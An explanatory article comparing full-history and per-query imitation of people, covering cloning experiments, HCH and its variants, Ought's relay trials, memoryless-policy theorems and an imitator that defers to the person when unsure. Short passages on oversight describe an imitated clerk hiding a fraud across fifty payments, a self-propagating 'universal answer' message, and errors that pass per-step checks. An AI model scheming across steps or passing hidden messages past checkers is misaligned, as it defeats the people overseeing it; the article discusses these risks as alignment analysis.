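# Imitating a person with the full interaction history or with the current input alone

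## Two definitions of imitating a person

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from recordings of someone else acting. Roboticists use it to train mechanical arms on recordings of a person steering the arm through a task. Developers of language models use a version of it in the first stage of training, when the model learns to predict, piece by piece, text that people wrote. Some AI safety researchers have proposed building advanced systems that only imitate people, arguing that a program that acts as a decent person would is unlikely to do anything catastrophic.

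The phrase "as the person would act" doesn't specify how much of the interaction an imitating program should take into account. Someone halfway through a conversation remembers the earlier questions and their own replies. The program can receive this history along with the newest question, or the newest question alone. It behaves differently in the two cases even when it imitates the person perfectly, given its input, and people who work on imitation disagree about which they want.

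### Terms and notation

The *demonstrator* is the person, or sometimes the group of people, whose behaviour the program copies. In the forum post *Just Imitate Humans?*, the demonstrator is a whole group of people in a house with a computer. They are shown images, videos and audio files, and they respond at the keyboard. What they type is the *output*, and everything that reaches them between one response and the next is the *input*.

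A conversation of T turns has inputs x_1 to x_T and outputs y_1 to y_T. The *history* before turn t is everything up to that point in order:

h_t = (x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, …, x_{t−1}, y_{t−1})

At the first turn, the history is empty. The same notation works for a robot, where x_t is the current camera image and joint positions and y_t is the next motor command. Roboticists call a complete run of these steps a *trajectory*.

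A *policy* is a rule that gives a probability to each possible output. It uses probabilities because people vary; the same person may greet the same friend differently on two mornings. P(y_t | h_t, x_t) is the probability that the demonstrator produces output y_t after history h_t and input x_t. An *imitation policy*, or *imitator*, written π, is a policy whose probabilities should match the demonstrator's.

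*Full-history imitation* requires the match at every turn, given everything that came before:

π(y_t | h_t, x_t) = P(y_t | h_t, x_t)

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) define policies this way in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, before introducing an imitator that hands the decision back to the person when it is unsure. For readers used to models in which behaviour depends on a current "state", they note that the state here is the whole history.

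*Per-query imitation* lets the output depend on the current input and nothing else:

π(y_t | x_t) = q(y_t | x_t)

Here q is some distribution over answers to that one input. The same question gets the same distribution at turn 1 and at turn 50, whatever happened in between. (There are two candidates for q, and they can be far apart. More on them below.)

The two definitions agree if a user pastes the whole transcript into every new message, because x_t then contains h_t. To keep the definitions distinct, "input" here always means the newest message or camera image without the earlier history.

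### Why full-history imitation reproduces whole conversations

The conversation has a partner, who also behaves according to some rule. Let μ(x_t | h_t) be the probability that the partner's next message is x_t after history h_t. Cohen and Hutter's field would call μ the environment, and it need not be a person. The chain rule of probability says that the probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each taken given all the steps before it. For a conversation with the demonstrator that comes to

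Pr(x_1, y_1, …, x_T, y_T) = μ(x_1) × P(y_1 | x_1) × μ(x_2 | h_2) × P(y_2 | h_2, x_2) × … × μ(x_T | h_T) × P(y_T | h_T, x_T)

When the imitator replaces the demonstrator, the μ factors stay the same, because the partner reacts only to the words exchanged. A π factor replaces each P factor, and under full-history imitation the two are equal. The product does not change, so every possible conversation is exactly as likely with the imitator as with the demonstrator. The imitator therefore matches the *joint distribution*, the probabilities of whole sequences of outputs together with the inputs that prompted them.

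The argument holds for any partner, including a patient one, a hostile one, or a program that adapts each question to the last answer in order to catch the imitator out. No such test can succeed, however long it runs, because the imitator produces any given pattern of answers as often as the real person does.

The argument needs two conditions. First, the match must hold at every history the conversation can reach, including histories that appear in nobody's records. Learned imitators often fail to meet this condition, which can lead to exposure bias, the mismatch that arises when a model trained on the demonstrator's histories must act on histories it has produced itself. Second, the partner must know nothing about the demonstrator beyond the record. An old friend who asks "How is the new flat?" reveals that the demonstrator has a new flat, and probabilities estimated from conversations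 with strangers do not account for such information.

Under per-query imitation the substitution goes differently. For a given list of inputs, the probability of the outputs is

q(y_1 | x_1) × q(y_2 | x_2) × … × q(y_T | x_T)

This is a product of single-answer distributions, so the answers are independent of one another once the questions are fixed. Only the partner can carry information forward, for instance by quoting an earlier answer in the next question.

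### Leeds and York

Suppose that 70% of a population of demonstrators live in Leeds and 30% in York, and that they all answer correctly whenever someone asks where they live. A partner asks an imitator of this population "Where do you live?" three times in one conversation, perhaps with other talk in between.

With full-history imitation, the first answer is "Leeds" with probability 0.7, since nothing in the history yet indicates where the person lives. If the first answer is "Leeds", the second must follow the demonstrators who have already said "Leeds" in this conversation. All of them live there, so the second and third answers are "Leeds" with probability 1. If the first answer is "York", which has probability 0.3, the later answers are "York" for the same reason, so the imitator never contradicts itself in either case.

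Per-query imitation draws from the 70/30 distribution afresh each time. The possible conversations then have these probabilities:

| Three answers | Demonstrators, and full-history imitation | Per-query imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Leeds every time | 0.700 | 0.343 |
| York every time | 0.300 | 0.027 |
| Leeds twice, York once | 0 | 0.441 |
| Leeds once, York twice | 0 | 0.189 |

The three answers agree with probability 0.7³ + 0.3³ = 0.37. In the other 63% of conversations the imitator claims to live in both cities. With ten answers instead of three, the chance that they all agree drops below 3%.

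Yet each single answer has exactly the right distribution. If an examiner collects only the second answer from each of ten thousand conversations, about 70% will be "Leeds" and 30% "York", for both imitators and for the real population. The *marginal distributions*, the probabilities of each output taken alone, are right, but the joint distribution is wrong. Discarding the contradictory conversations does not correct the joint distribution, because the answer is "Leeds" in 93% of those that remain (0.343 out of 0.37), compared with 70% in the population.

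Per-query imitation does not always lead to contradiction. If the demonstrator is one woman who lives in Leeds, then q gives "Leeds" probability 1 and the answers always agree. Contradictions arise from anything that differs between conversations but stays fixed within each one. Home towns vary this way across a population of demonstrators. A single person's answers can too, as when someone asked to think of a number picks one at random and then sticks to it. Full-history imitation is only as consistent as the demonstrators are. If one in a hundred of them absent-mindedly names a previous address, the imitator will do so at the same rate.

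Matching the joint distribution is a stricter requirement than matching the marginals. *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning* (2023), a theoretical study of learning from demonstrations, treats the two goals separately. To get from the marginals to the joint distribution, it assumes that the demonstrator has bounded memory and choice probabilities that change smoothly with its observations. Even with these assumptions, the error bound for the joint distribution has an additional term.

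*Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) proves that, without assumptions of that kind, matching the trajectories of an arbitrary history-dependent expert may take an amount of data exponential in the number of steps. For S possible states and H steps, there are cases in which (S−1)^(H−1) − 1 recorded trajectories are not enough for any learning algorithm. With eleven states and eleven steps, that is just under ten billion trajectories. In the construction behind the proof, the expert does the same thing at every step until the last, where the action may depend arbitrarily on the entire route. The number of possible routes multiplies with every step, and the data don't show how the expert would act at the end of a route that was never recorded. This worst case rules out a guarantee for every conceivable demonstrator, but it doesn't rule out good imitation of people. People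 usually respond alike to conversations that are nearly alike, and a learner can exploit this.

### Asked cold, or averaged over transcripts

In the Leeds and York example, the single-answer distribution q was easy to specify. Now suppose the input is "Are you sure?"

One candidate for q is the *fresh-question target*, which is what the demonstrator would answer if given this input with nothing before it. In symbols, q(y | x) = P(y | empty history, x). For example, a person asked "Are you sure?" at the start of a conversation would answer "About what?"

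The other candidate is the *pooled target*, the demonstrator's answers to this input averaged over the histories in which it occurred in the data:

q(y | x) = sum over all histories h of w(h | x) × P(y | h, x)

The weight w(h | x) is the share of the recorded occurrences of x that came after history h. In real transcripts, "Are you sure?" comes after things like a train time, a sum or a promise, and the replies are things like "Yes, I looked it up this morning", "No, sorry, it's 48" and "I said I'd come, didn't I?" The pooled target averages these replies even though they answer different questions. It gives "About what?" almost no probability, because hardly anyone opens a conversation with "Are you sure?"

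Suppose the imitator has just said that the train leaves at 9:15, and the partner asks, "Are you sure?" With the fresh-question target, the imitator replies "About what?", which forgets the train but makes sense as a response to that question alone. With the pooled target, it may reply "No, sorry, it's 48." The demonstrator would not have given either reply about the train.

Proposals for imitating people in AI alignment tend to define the imitation by the current question alone. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, alignment researcher Paul Christiano (posting as paulfchristiano, 2018) describes a hypothetical machine that answers a question Q by perfectly imitating how a man named Hugh would answer Q if Hugh could consult the machine. The definition does not include any earlier questions.

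A policy trained in the ordinary way learns the pooled target. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) describes behavioural cloning, the standard imitation method in robotics. In its simplest form, it splits the recorded demonstrations into separate pairs of observation and action, then fits a policy that makes each recorded action as probable as possible given its observation. Splitting them discards the order of the pairs, so for each observation the policy learns the demonstrated behaviour averaged over all the histories that preceded it.

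The fresh-question target depends only on the person, while the pooled target also depends on who happened to ask what. Suppose that interviewers in the Leeds and York population put the question once to each Leeds resident and twice to each York resident. Every hundred people then give 70 answers of "Leeds" and 60 of "York", so the pooled target gives "York" a probability of 46%. The fresh-question target still gives it 30%, the share of people who live in York. However, the fresh-question target can be hard to estimate from transcripts, which may contain no example of the input coming first. An engineer who wants to know how people answer "Are you sure?" as an opening question will probably have to ask them.

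An example from the appendix of the same robotics paper shows how much the two targets can differ. A walker starts in a corridor of n cells and succeeds by reaching either end. The demonstrator tosses a fair coin at the first step and then keeps walking in the chosen direction, so every demonstration succeeds within n steps. A clone that receives only its current cell as input has no record of which direction it chose. Trained on the flattened data, it learns the pooled target. Near the right-hand end, most of the recorded walkers were heading right, because they could have started in any of the many cells to the left, so the clone mostly steps right there. Near the middle, it is about equally likely to step left or right. Lazzati and colleagues calculate that in a long corridor the clone reaches an end within n steps with probability 1 − e^(−2), about 86%.

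They do not work out the fresh-question version, but it is easy to do. A demonstrator placed in any cell with no history tosses a fair coin to choose a direction, so the clone does the same at every step. In a corridor of 1,000 cells, a thousand steps seldom take the clone more than a few dozen cells from where it began, and it reaches an end in roughly one run in twenty. The pooled clone does better because the current cell gives some information about the history. A full-history imitator can infer its direction from its previous step, so it always reaches an end.

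If the clone also sees the number of the current step, it can exactly match the demonstrator's marginal distribution at each step, meaning how often the demonstrator is in each cell and which way it then moves. The joint distribution over whole trajectories still differs, because the clone can turn around and the demonstrator never does.

### How much real demonstrators depend on the past

All of these differences disappear if the demonstrator responds to the current input alone. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) calls such a demonstrator a *Markovian* expert. An expert is *non-Markovian* if past observations also affect their choices, for instance because the task requires keeping track of time. The paper says human experts are inevitably non-Markovian because they draw on their earlier actions, unstated preferences and other things the recording leaves out, even when they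 try not to.

That assertion is plausible, and Lazzati and colleagues made a measurement that bears on it. They used Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks for a robot arm with 50 human demonstrations each. They trained policies on half of the demonstrations and tested how well they could predict the human's actions in the other half from observations of different ages. The best predictions came from an observation ten steps old, about half a second. If the demonstrators had reacted only to the current observation, an older one could not have predicted their actions better. Reaction time may explain some of this, so the result does not show that the demonstrators were following long plans. It does show that their actions depended on more than the current observation, even in a task as simple as moving a pot.

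In one task, human demonstrators open the bottom drawer of a cabinet. They lower the gripper to the handle, pause for several steps, perhaps to make sure of the grip, and then pull. The scene barely changes during the pause, so a policy that sees only the current input cannot tell the start of the pause from its end. At each step it waits with some probability and otherwise moves, which makes the length of its pause random. Lazzati and colleagues found that the policy's prediction errors rose sharply at this point, and that in its own runs it strayed from the demonstrated path there and performed poorly afterwards.

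*Chronos* (2026), which presents a robot-learning method that uses the full history, states that a policy based on the current observation is adequate only if that observation is a *sufficient statistic* for the expert's decision, meaning that it contains everything about the past that bears on the decision. This condition fails when two histories lead to the same observation but the expert acts differently after each. For example, "Are you sure?" can follow a train time or a sum, and the person being imitated would answer differently in each case. The condition also suggests that an imitator might not need the full history if it keeps the part that bears on the decision.

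This leaves four positions. Per-query imitation answers each input on its own, and its advocates usually have the fresh-question target in mind. Full-history imitation conditions on everything so far. A third kind of imitator reads the whole history but does not treat its own earlier outputs as evidence about the person it is imitating. A fourth keeps only part of the past, such as a summary or the window of recent observations that *BPP* (2026) defines as a robot's history. The dispute is about whether the answers in one conversation agree with each other, whether mistakes in the record cause more mistakes, and how much of a person a transcript can capture. Access to more of the past does not settle the dispute by itself. In the robot experiments of *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (2026), policies given the history fitted the demonstrations more closely but could still perform worse.

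## The case for answering each input on its own

Most people who want per-query imitation want it as a building block. An imitation of one person answering one question is no more capable than that person, but a developer can run thousands of these imitations and pass small questions between them. Together they might solve problems that no single person could, while each step remains a few minutes of ordinary human thought that someone else can check. On this view, the history is left out on purpose so that a checker can judge each step from its input alone.

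### Hugh and his machine

Christiano first posted the best-known version, HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), in January 2016. In it, Hugh can answer a question at once or first put questions of his own to a machine that imitates him. An imitated Hugh answers every question the real one types in, and he too has a machine, with further imitated Hughs behind it. Christiano offered this as the best way he had so far to specify a person's "enlightened judgment" precisely, but said it had plenty of problems.

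The definition ignores earlier questions, so two questions from Hugh go to two separate imitations. Each starts out as Hugh was when he sat down, and neither knows that the other exists. Every call therefore has the fresh-question target. Within a call, an imitated Hugh remembers the questions he has asked and the answers he got, but only until he sends his reply.

Ought, an organisation that studied this way of working with human volunteers, illustrates it with a multiplication in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. The question is "What is 351 × 5019?" Suppose Hugh is comfortable multiplying by a single digit but not by more. The work might then go as follows:

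| Who | Question received | Asks the machine | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real Hugh | 351 × 5019? | 300 × 5019? and 50 × 5019? | 1,761,669 |
| First level, copy A | 300 × 5019? | 3 × 5019? | 1,505,700 |
| First level, copy B | 50 × 5019? | 5 × 5019? | 250,950 |
| Second level, copy C | 3 × 5019? | nothing | 15,057 |
| Second level, copy D | 5 × 5019? | nothing | 25,095 |

Copy C multiplies 5,019 by 3 without knowing that the full problem is 5,019 times 351. Copy A adds two zeros to C's result, copy B adds one zero to his own, and the real Hugh adds their two replies to 5,019. If C had written 15,047 instead of 15,057, anyone who saw only his question and answer could have caught the mistake.

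The same pattern might work for harder problems. In the comments under Christiano's post, a reader called Vaniver imagines Hugh facing a mathematical conjecture. Hugh can't prove it yet, but he can see that he could if he had lemmas A, B and C, so he asks the machine for each. The copy who receives A breaks it into smaller lemmas, and this continues until a copy receives one he can prove directly. Vaniver notes that the copies might prove the same lemma thousands of times, because copies in one branch can't see the work done in others.

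The scheme depends on Hugh making the questions smaller. If he passes Q along unchanged, so does every copy of him, and nobody does any work. The definition then also fails to settle what the machine answers, because it defines the machine as whatever imitates Hugh using the machine. If Hugh asks the machine Q and repeats the reply, a machine that always says "yes" fits the definition, and so does one that always says "no". When a commenter raised the possibility of multiple solutions, Christiano agreed that HCH is not unique if questions can lead back to themselves, and added that someone would have to rule out the bad solutions.

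The same commenter proposed a concrete case of such a tree of people, with ten levels, in which each person has one day and can ask the level below ten questions. Christiano guessed that this was roughly enough to get from no calculus to general relativity, at least if the people could also pass each other pointers, which are labels that stand for a body of data without showing it. He said that most people were less optimistic. The ten levels contain about 1.1 billion people, who together do about three million years' work, but each person has only a day, and the commenter doubted that a day was enough even to become fluent in calculus. They disagree about whether the group as a whole can understand something that none of its members has had time to learn.

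### Strong HCH: copies that can be asked again

In the original post, a copy of Hugh disappears once he has replied. A later variant, strong HCH, lets the person who consulted a copy go back to that copy. The original then became known as weak HCH.

Ought describes the mechanism in a review that draws mostly on Christiano's work. Hugh writes to an agent labeled @1. He gets back a reply and a new label, @2, for the same agent after the exchange. Only the agent at @2 remembers the first question. Hugh can write to either version as often as he likes, and no exchange alters an existing version. Christiano's designs for building agents out of copies of other agents also work this way.

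*Paul's research agenda FAQ* (Zhu, 2018) gives a different definition of strong HCH, in which people can talk to each other directly and read and write a shared external memory. Christiano endorsed this guide to his research as a reasonable account of his views, though he might have put many small points differently. With unalterable versions, a copy receives information only through messages and labels that someone handed to him, whereas with a shared memory, what one copy writes can affect another in a distant branch who never dealt with him. Ought avoids such side effects because without them each worker's job is easy to state, namely to return whatever most helps the agent who asked. The account with unalterable versions is therefore closer to what Christiano built, even though he approved the guide as a whole.

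Zhu reports that most readers took "HCH" to mean the weak form, while Christiano had come to use it for the strong one. The 2016 definition covers only a question and an answer, so it describes weak HCH.

In Strong HCH, imitation is no longer per-query once someone asks a copy a follow-up question. The copy responds to his whole conversation so far, so within that conversation he is a full-history imitation of Hugh. This makes clarification possible. For example, the real Hugh can ask copy A, "How did you get that?", and A can explain, whereas a fresh copy wouldn't know what "that" meant.

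Keeping the history also invites an objection about training. Nobody can build the perfect machine, so the practical proposal is to approximate it in rounds. In each round, a person answers questions with help from copies of a program, and developers train a new program to imitate the assisted person. The new program becomes the helper in the next round. If the helper becomes more capable than the person and its copies keep their memory, the person can hand the entire question to one copy and keep telling it to continue. The person then no longer breaks the question into parts and becomes redundant as a manager.

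The developers could tell the person not to do this, but they would then have to weigh capability against oversight in deciding how strictly to enforce the rule. One copy that works for a month may achieve more than many short-lived ones, but it is harder to check. The objection also applies, in a milder form, to the idealised version. A single imitated Hugh who answers follow-ups for a thousand years is a man thinking for a very long time, so the argument for short, separate judgements no longer applies to him.

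### A trial with ten-minute turns

Ought notes that a real person's state of mind cannot be stored and resumed. In experiments, it works around this by having a new worker read the written record of what the previous worker did, and it accepts that anything the previous worker thought but didn't write down is lost.

Goldhaber and Evans describe one such trial in *solving math problems by relay*. Between September and November 2018, 103 programmers volunteered to work on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of problems that require both mathematics and programming. The first player saw the puzzle, made notes in a shared document and wrote code in a shared editor. After ten minutes, a new player who had seen none of this work took over the document and editor. The chain ended when someone produced an answer the website accepted.

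The players started 40 puzzles and solved four. Goldhaber and Evans estimated that one of their players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes for a puzzle. The relay used 288 turns totaling 48 hours, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle. Many puzzles got less time than that, because 15 had chains of five people or fewer. The low success rate may partly reflect puzzles that the players dropped early.

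The longest chain's failure is harder to excuse. Forty-one players spent nearly seven hours on one puzzle and made real progress, but a wrong line of code remained in the program through to the last player. Each new player had ten minutes to understand the puzzle, read the program and find the error. On another puzzle, 13 attempts brought the answer to within a hundred-millionth of the correct value but did not solve it.

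One of the players later said that he sometimes opened a ten-page document with no clear next step, and reading it took up his whole turn. He felt most useful when an earlier player had left a self-contained job. In one puzzle about prime numbers, for example, the next step was to write a fast test for whether a number is prime, which he could do in ten minutes without understanding the rest. Debugging was rarely self-contained, because finding a bug often meant understanding both the puzzle and the program.

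Goldhaber and Evans conclude that relay is probably less efficient than working alone when players are inexperienced. They did not compare the two rigorously, and practised players might have learned to divide the work better. Goldhaber later said the trial was not particularly informative about the larger question, since the puzzles, the teams or the software could each have caused the failures.

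The relay has another weakness as a test of HCH. Every player saw the whole puzzle and inherited all the notes, whereas HCH would give most people a small question that makes sense by itself. Ought's next experiments, in 2019, used software called Mosaic to arrange the work as a tree in which each person saw only their own sub-question. The relay does show that starting afresh takes time. Each newcomer has to catch up before doing anything useful, which can take an entire ten-minute turn.

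### When memory makes no difference to the score

Another argument for ignoring history is mathematical and does not depend on breaking tasks into parts. It applies to a *Markov decision process*, a model in which the probabilities of the next input x' depend only on the current input x and the output y chosen in response, written p(x' | x, y). In such a model the current input is the full *state*. In draughts, for example, the position and whose turn it is determine which positions each move can produce, however the players got there.

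Let π be any policy that uses the history, for instance the demonstrator's. Define a second policy, π', that sees only the current input and the number of the turn:

π'_t(y | x) = Pr_π(y_t = y | x_t = x)

In words, π' takes all the occasions on which π meets input x at turn t, whatever came before, and copies the proportions in which π then chooses each output. Derman and Strauch (1966), in *A Note on Memoryless Rules for Controlling Sequential Control Processes*, proved that the two policies then produce every pair of input and output equally often at every turn. The proof is an induction over turns:

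1. At turn 1 both policies face the same first input, and π' chooses its output with the same probabilities as π by definition. The pair (x_1, y_1) therefore has the same distribution under both.

2. Suppose the pair (x_t, y_t) has the same distribution under both. The probability that the next input is x' equals the sum, over all x and y, of Pr(x_t = x, y_t = y) × p(x' | x, y). The first factor is the same under both policies by assumption. The second belongs to the environment and doesn't depend on the policy. So the next input has the same distribution under both.

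3. Given that input, π' chooses its output in the same proportions as π does, again by definition. The pair (x_{t+1}, y_{t+1}) therefore has the same distribution too, and the argument repeats for every later turn.

Suppose the agent earns points at each turn based on that turn's input and output, and its score is the total. The expected total depends only on how often each input-output pair occurs at each turn, so π and π' score the same. *Markovian Policy* (Mansour, 1999) gives a short version of the same proof. Mansour's *The Return Function* applies it to totals over a fixed number of turns, to long-run averages and to *discounted* totals, in which later points count for less. For every score of this kind, discarding the demonstrator's memory doesn't change the expected score.

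The corridor clone from the previous section succeeds in about 86% of runs when it is given only its current cell. If it is also given the step number, it must therefore succeed every time, because whether the walker has arrived by step n depends only on its position at a single step.

The policy needs the step number as an input. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) gives a simple example in which no policy can match an agent's average action counts without it. The agent picks one of two actions at random at the first step and takes the first action at every later step, so on average it takes the second action half a time in total. A policy without the step number takes the second action with the same probability at every step. Its average count over an endless run cannot be one half, because the count is zero if that probability is zero and grows without limit otherwise.

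The memoryless counterpart must also be able to choose at random. It may need to do so even when the demonstrator follows a perfectly predictable rule that depends on the past, because it has to cover all the histories that lead to the same input.

The theorem supports HCH less than it might seem to, because the policy π' is the pooled target, computed separately for each turn, while HCH's target is what Hugh would say with nothing before the question. In the corridor, knowing the step number would not help a clone with the fresh-question target, because a person placed in a cell with no history has no reason to prefer either direction.

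### Scores of whole sequences, and inputs that leave something out

A night watchman has two rooms to check and makes two rounds. He tosses a coin at his desk to choose the first room, then checks the other one on the second round. His memoryless counterpart sees the same desk before each round, so he tosses a coin both times. Each room still gets one visit a night on average, so any score that adds up points for each visit has the same average for both men. But the watchman checks both rooms every night, while his counterpart checks both on only about half of nights. The theorem doesn't cover scores that depend on the whole night, such as whether both rooms were checked.

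This distinction matters in robotics when a designer wants a machine to explore its surroundings evenly. If the designer measures evenness by averaging over many runs, memoryless policies are sufficient. In *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022) measure it on a single run and prove that memoryless policies are then not sufficient in general. For example, a robot may visit every room equally often over many runs but miss one room in a particular run. They also prove that finding the best policy that uses the history is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case. This is a practical reason to prefer memoryless policies even where they explore less evenly.

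Imitation can raise the same issue, because the theorem covers the average of many runs and does not guarantee that each run will resemble the demonstrator's. *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (2025) includes imitation learning among the tasks that can be scored on a single run, and reports that a planning method designed for this setting outperforms the alternatives it was compared with.

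In conversation the argument fails earlier, because the latest message is seldom the full state. Suppose a partner says "Pick a number, one or two" and then "Which did you pick?" The demonstrator picks either number with equal probability and repeats it. The memoryless counterpart also gives each answer half the time at both turns, but in half of the conversations its two answers differ. When they differ, the partner, who remembers the first answer, says, "That isn't what you told me." The demonstrator never hears this sentence, so the third input has the wrong distribution, and the counterpart has no record of how the demonstrator would respond. Step 2 of the proof fails because the partner's next message depends on more than the latest exchange, so the theorem no longer guarantees even the probabilities of single answers.

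Ought recognised this difficulty. To let a system of short-lived workers hold a conversation with a user, Ought proposes posing a new top-level question after each of the user's messages, with a pointer to everything observed so far. This restores the history to the input, so the system as a whole no longer answers each message on its own, although the workers can still answer small questions separately.

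### A succession of people who have just arrived

Over a long task, a per-query imitator behaves like an office whose staff changes after every message. Each person is competent and has a lifetime of general knowledge, but knows about this task only what the current input contains. A newcomer can carry on with a half-finished program if a clear comment explains what to do next, but won't know what to continue if the input is only an instruction to continue. The office can complete a project that takes months only if the inputs include the plan.

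Supporters of this view see the restriction to the current input as a safeguard. Suppose an imitated clerk wanted to divert money through fifty small payments. The clerk who receives the thirty-first invoice wouldn't know about the previous thirty. To continue the scheme, he would need some sign of it in the invoice or the ledger, where an auditor could find it too. A commenter on the relay trial compares such a system to a bureaucracy in which everyone simply does their job, so anyone who follows the official flow of documents can see everything that is going on. The commenter adds that training doesn't produce this by default, since people in real bureaucracies gossip and tell the boss what the boss wants to hear.

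A plan can also persist when no one remembers it. The commenter under Christiano's post worried about odd solutions such as a "universal answer", a message that persuades whoever reads it to give the same message as their own reply. Each new Hugh would pass it on despite having no memory of earlier exchanges. Forgetting doesn't prevent this, so the argument for safety depends on someone inspecting the messages and recognising what they do.

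Checking each answer separately can miss errors that are visible only in context. Zhu gives the example of an operator who wants to raise YouTube's revenue. One group of helpers proposes increasing the number of views, which is a sensible subgoal. Another group receives the subgoal without the reason for it and counts every view three times. A checker who sees only the second group's question and result would find that the number went up, as requested. Ought also worries that workers could each act well on what they can see while the whole goes wrong. It suggests letting a worker inspect the entire tree of questions, but doubts that people who each see only a small part could reason well about something so large.

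In principle, nothing limits what the office can compute. Ought points out that each worker could carry out one step of a universal Turing machine, a simple abstract device that can run any program, as long as the inputs carry the device's tape from one worker to the next. The workers can therefore run any program that somebody has written down, but this doesn't show that they can find the right program or recognise which parts of a problem belong together. Zhu asks how an HCH built from someone who knows no calculus could design a rocket, and thinks weak HCH would struggle because nobody in it keeps what they have learned. Strong HCH might manage by storing the knowledge in shared memory, with the people acting rather like ants in a colony, though Zhu is unsure how this would work in detail.

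Answering each input on its own has more concrete benefits for whoever trains the imitator. As another commenter on the relay trial observes, a researcher can record many people working for ten minutes but hardly anyone working for ten years. If inputs have a maximum size, the number of possible inputs is finite however long the task runs, whereas the number of possible histories multiplies with every turn. The developer can also store the answer to a question and reuse it whenever the question recurs. This approach works best for tasks like the multiplication, where every sub-question is self-contained. In the 41-player relay, every player could see the faulty line, but recognising the fault took more understanding than anyone could acquire in one turn.

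## The case for conditioning on everything so far

A programmer who had worked on that puzzle for all seven hours would have had time to learn what each line of the program was for. Most long tasks rely on this kind of memory. The most direct way to imitate a person who has it is to give the imitator the same past, so that nobody has to decide in advance which parts matter. If the imitator's probabilities match the person's after every history, then by the chain-rule argument given earlier, any full sequence of events is as likely with the imitator as with the person.

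Learning such an imitator is harder than defining it. Until recently, formal work on imitation made the problem easier by letting the world restart. The learner practises on many separate episodes, and a mistake in one does not carry over to the next. Cohen and colleagues compare this to a driver who gets a new car after every crash. Their example of a job without restarts is that of a sales representative who emails a software company's potential clients. Nobody can restart a relationship with a real client, and no simulation would cover everything that clients might need.

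Their own setting has no restarts, even for training. The person and the environment may both respond to everything that has happened so far. The imitator begins with no observations of the person and learns while it acts, so its early mistakes have real consequences, but it can hand any decision back to the person.

### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

The programmers start with a list of *demonstrator models*. Each model m is a complete guess at the person's policy, so it gives a probability m(y | h_t, x_t) to every output y after every possible history. The list can be infinite as long as its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. For example, it could contain every program that computes a policy in time proportional to the length of its input. Each model gets a prior weight w(m) above zero, and the weights add to 1. If the models are programs, one option is to halve the weight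 for every extra bit of program length.

At each turn the imitator does the following:

1. It updates the weights. A model's new weight is proportional to w(m) multiplied by m(y_k | h_k, x_k) for every earlier turn k at which the person chose the output. The imitator's own outputs are not in this product, since they are not samples of the person's behaviour, but they stay in the history that each model reads.

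2. It ranks the models by weight and keeps those it will take seriously. A model stays if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. The programmers choose α, a number between 0 and 1, and a smaller α keeps more models.

3. For each output, it takes the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives. It then produces that output with exactly this probability.

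4. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the leftover probability, written θ_t, the imitator asks the person to choose.

Step 3 makes the imitator cautious. If even one of the kept models implies that the person would never do something, the imitator won't do it unaided.

### One step by hand

Suppose a receptionist offers each visitor either tea or coffee. The input is always that another visitor has arrived. The list has two models with a prior weight of 0.5 each, and α is 0.1. According to model A, she tosses a coin to choose the first drink and after that switches drinks each time with probability 0.9. According to model B, she ignores the past and offers tea with probability 0.6.

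The receptionist serves the first three visitors herself and offers tea, coffee, tea. Model A gives this sequence a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405, and model B gives it 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.144. The new weights are therefore about 0.74 for A and 0.26 for B. Both models stay, because 0.26 is more than 0.1 times their combined weight of 1. For the fourth visitor, the probabilities are:

| | Tea | Coffee |
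|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Model B | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Lower of the two | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The bottom row adds up to 0.5. The imitator offers tea with probability 0.1, offers coffee with probability 0.4, and asks the receptionist with the remaining probability of 0.5.

If model A is correct, the fourth visitor gets tea with probability 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15, compared with 0.1 if the receptionist were serving. As long as the true model is among those kept, the imitator makes no output more than 1 + θ_t times as likely as the person would, which here is 1.5 times. This is because the imitator never produces an output unaided more often than the person would, and asking adds at most θ_t times the person's own probability.

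Suppose the imitator also asks about the fourth and fifth visitors, and the receptionist offers coffee and then tea. Model B's weight falls to about 0.095 and the imitator drops it. With only one model left there can be no disagreement, so the imitator never asks again. If the receptionist was ignoring the past and alternated by chance, dropping model B was a mistake that the imitator will never correct. A smaller α would make this mistake less likely, but the imitator would keep asking for longer. A per-query imitator couldn't represent model A, because its input is the same for every visitor.

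### What the theorems guarantee

The theorems assume that one model on the list is exactly the person's policy. Let w* be that model's prior weight and n the number of possible outputs at each turn.

The first guarantee is that the imitator will probably never drop the true model:

Pr(the true model is kept at every turn) ≥ 1 − α/w*

For the receptionist this gives 1 − 0.1/0.5, or 80%. If α is a thousand times smaller than w*, it gives 99.9%. While the true model remains, θ_t equals the total gap between the person's probability of each action and the imitator's probability of taking that action unaided, so an imitator that rarely asks is also accurate.

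Another theorem limits how much the imitator asks, using E for the average over everything that might happen:

E[θ_1³ + θ_2³ + θ_3³ + …] ≤ s, where s = n × (24/w* + 12) / α³

The sum of infinitely many terms can be finite only if the terms shrink towards zero, so the imitator asks less and less often, though it may never stop entirely. If θ_t were 1/√t, for instance, the sum of the cubes would be finite, yet the imitator would ask about 200 times in the first 10,000 turns and about 2,000 times in the first million.

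The main result concerns events that the person would be unlikely to cause. Let B be any event within the first t turns, such as the loss of a client. Let P be its probability when the person acts throughout, and Q the probability that B happens with the imitator while the true model is kept at every turn. Then

Q ≤ t²s / [log(t²s / 27P) − 3 log log(1 + t^(2/3) s^(1/3) / 3P^(1/3))]³

As P approaches zero, the bracket grows without limit, so Q also approaches zero, but slowly, because P appears only inside logarithms. The bound loosens as t grows, unlike some guarantees for tasks that restart. The full probability of B also includes the chance that the imitator drops the true model, which is at most α/w* and does not depend on how rare B is.

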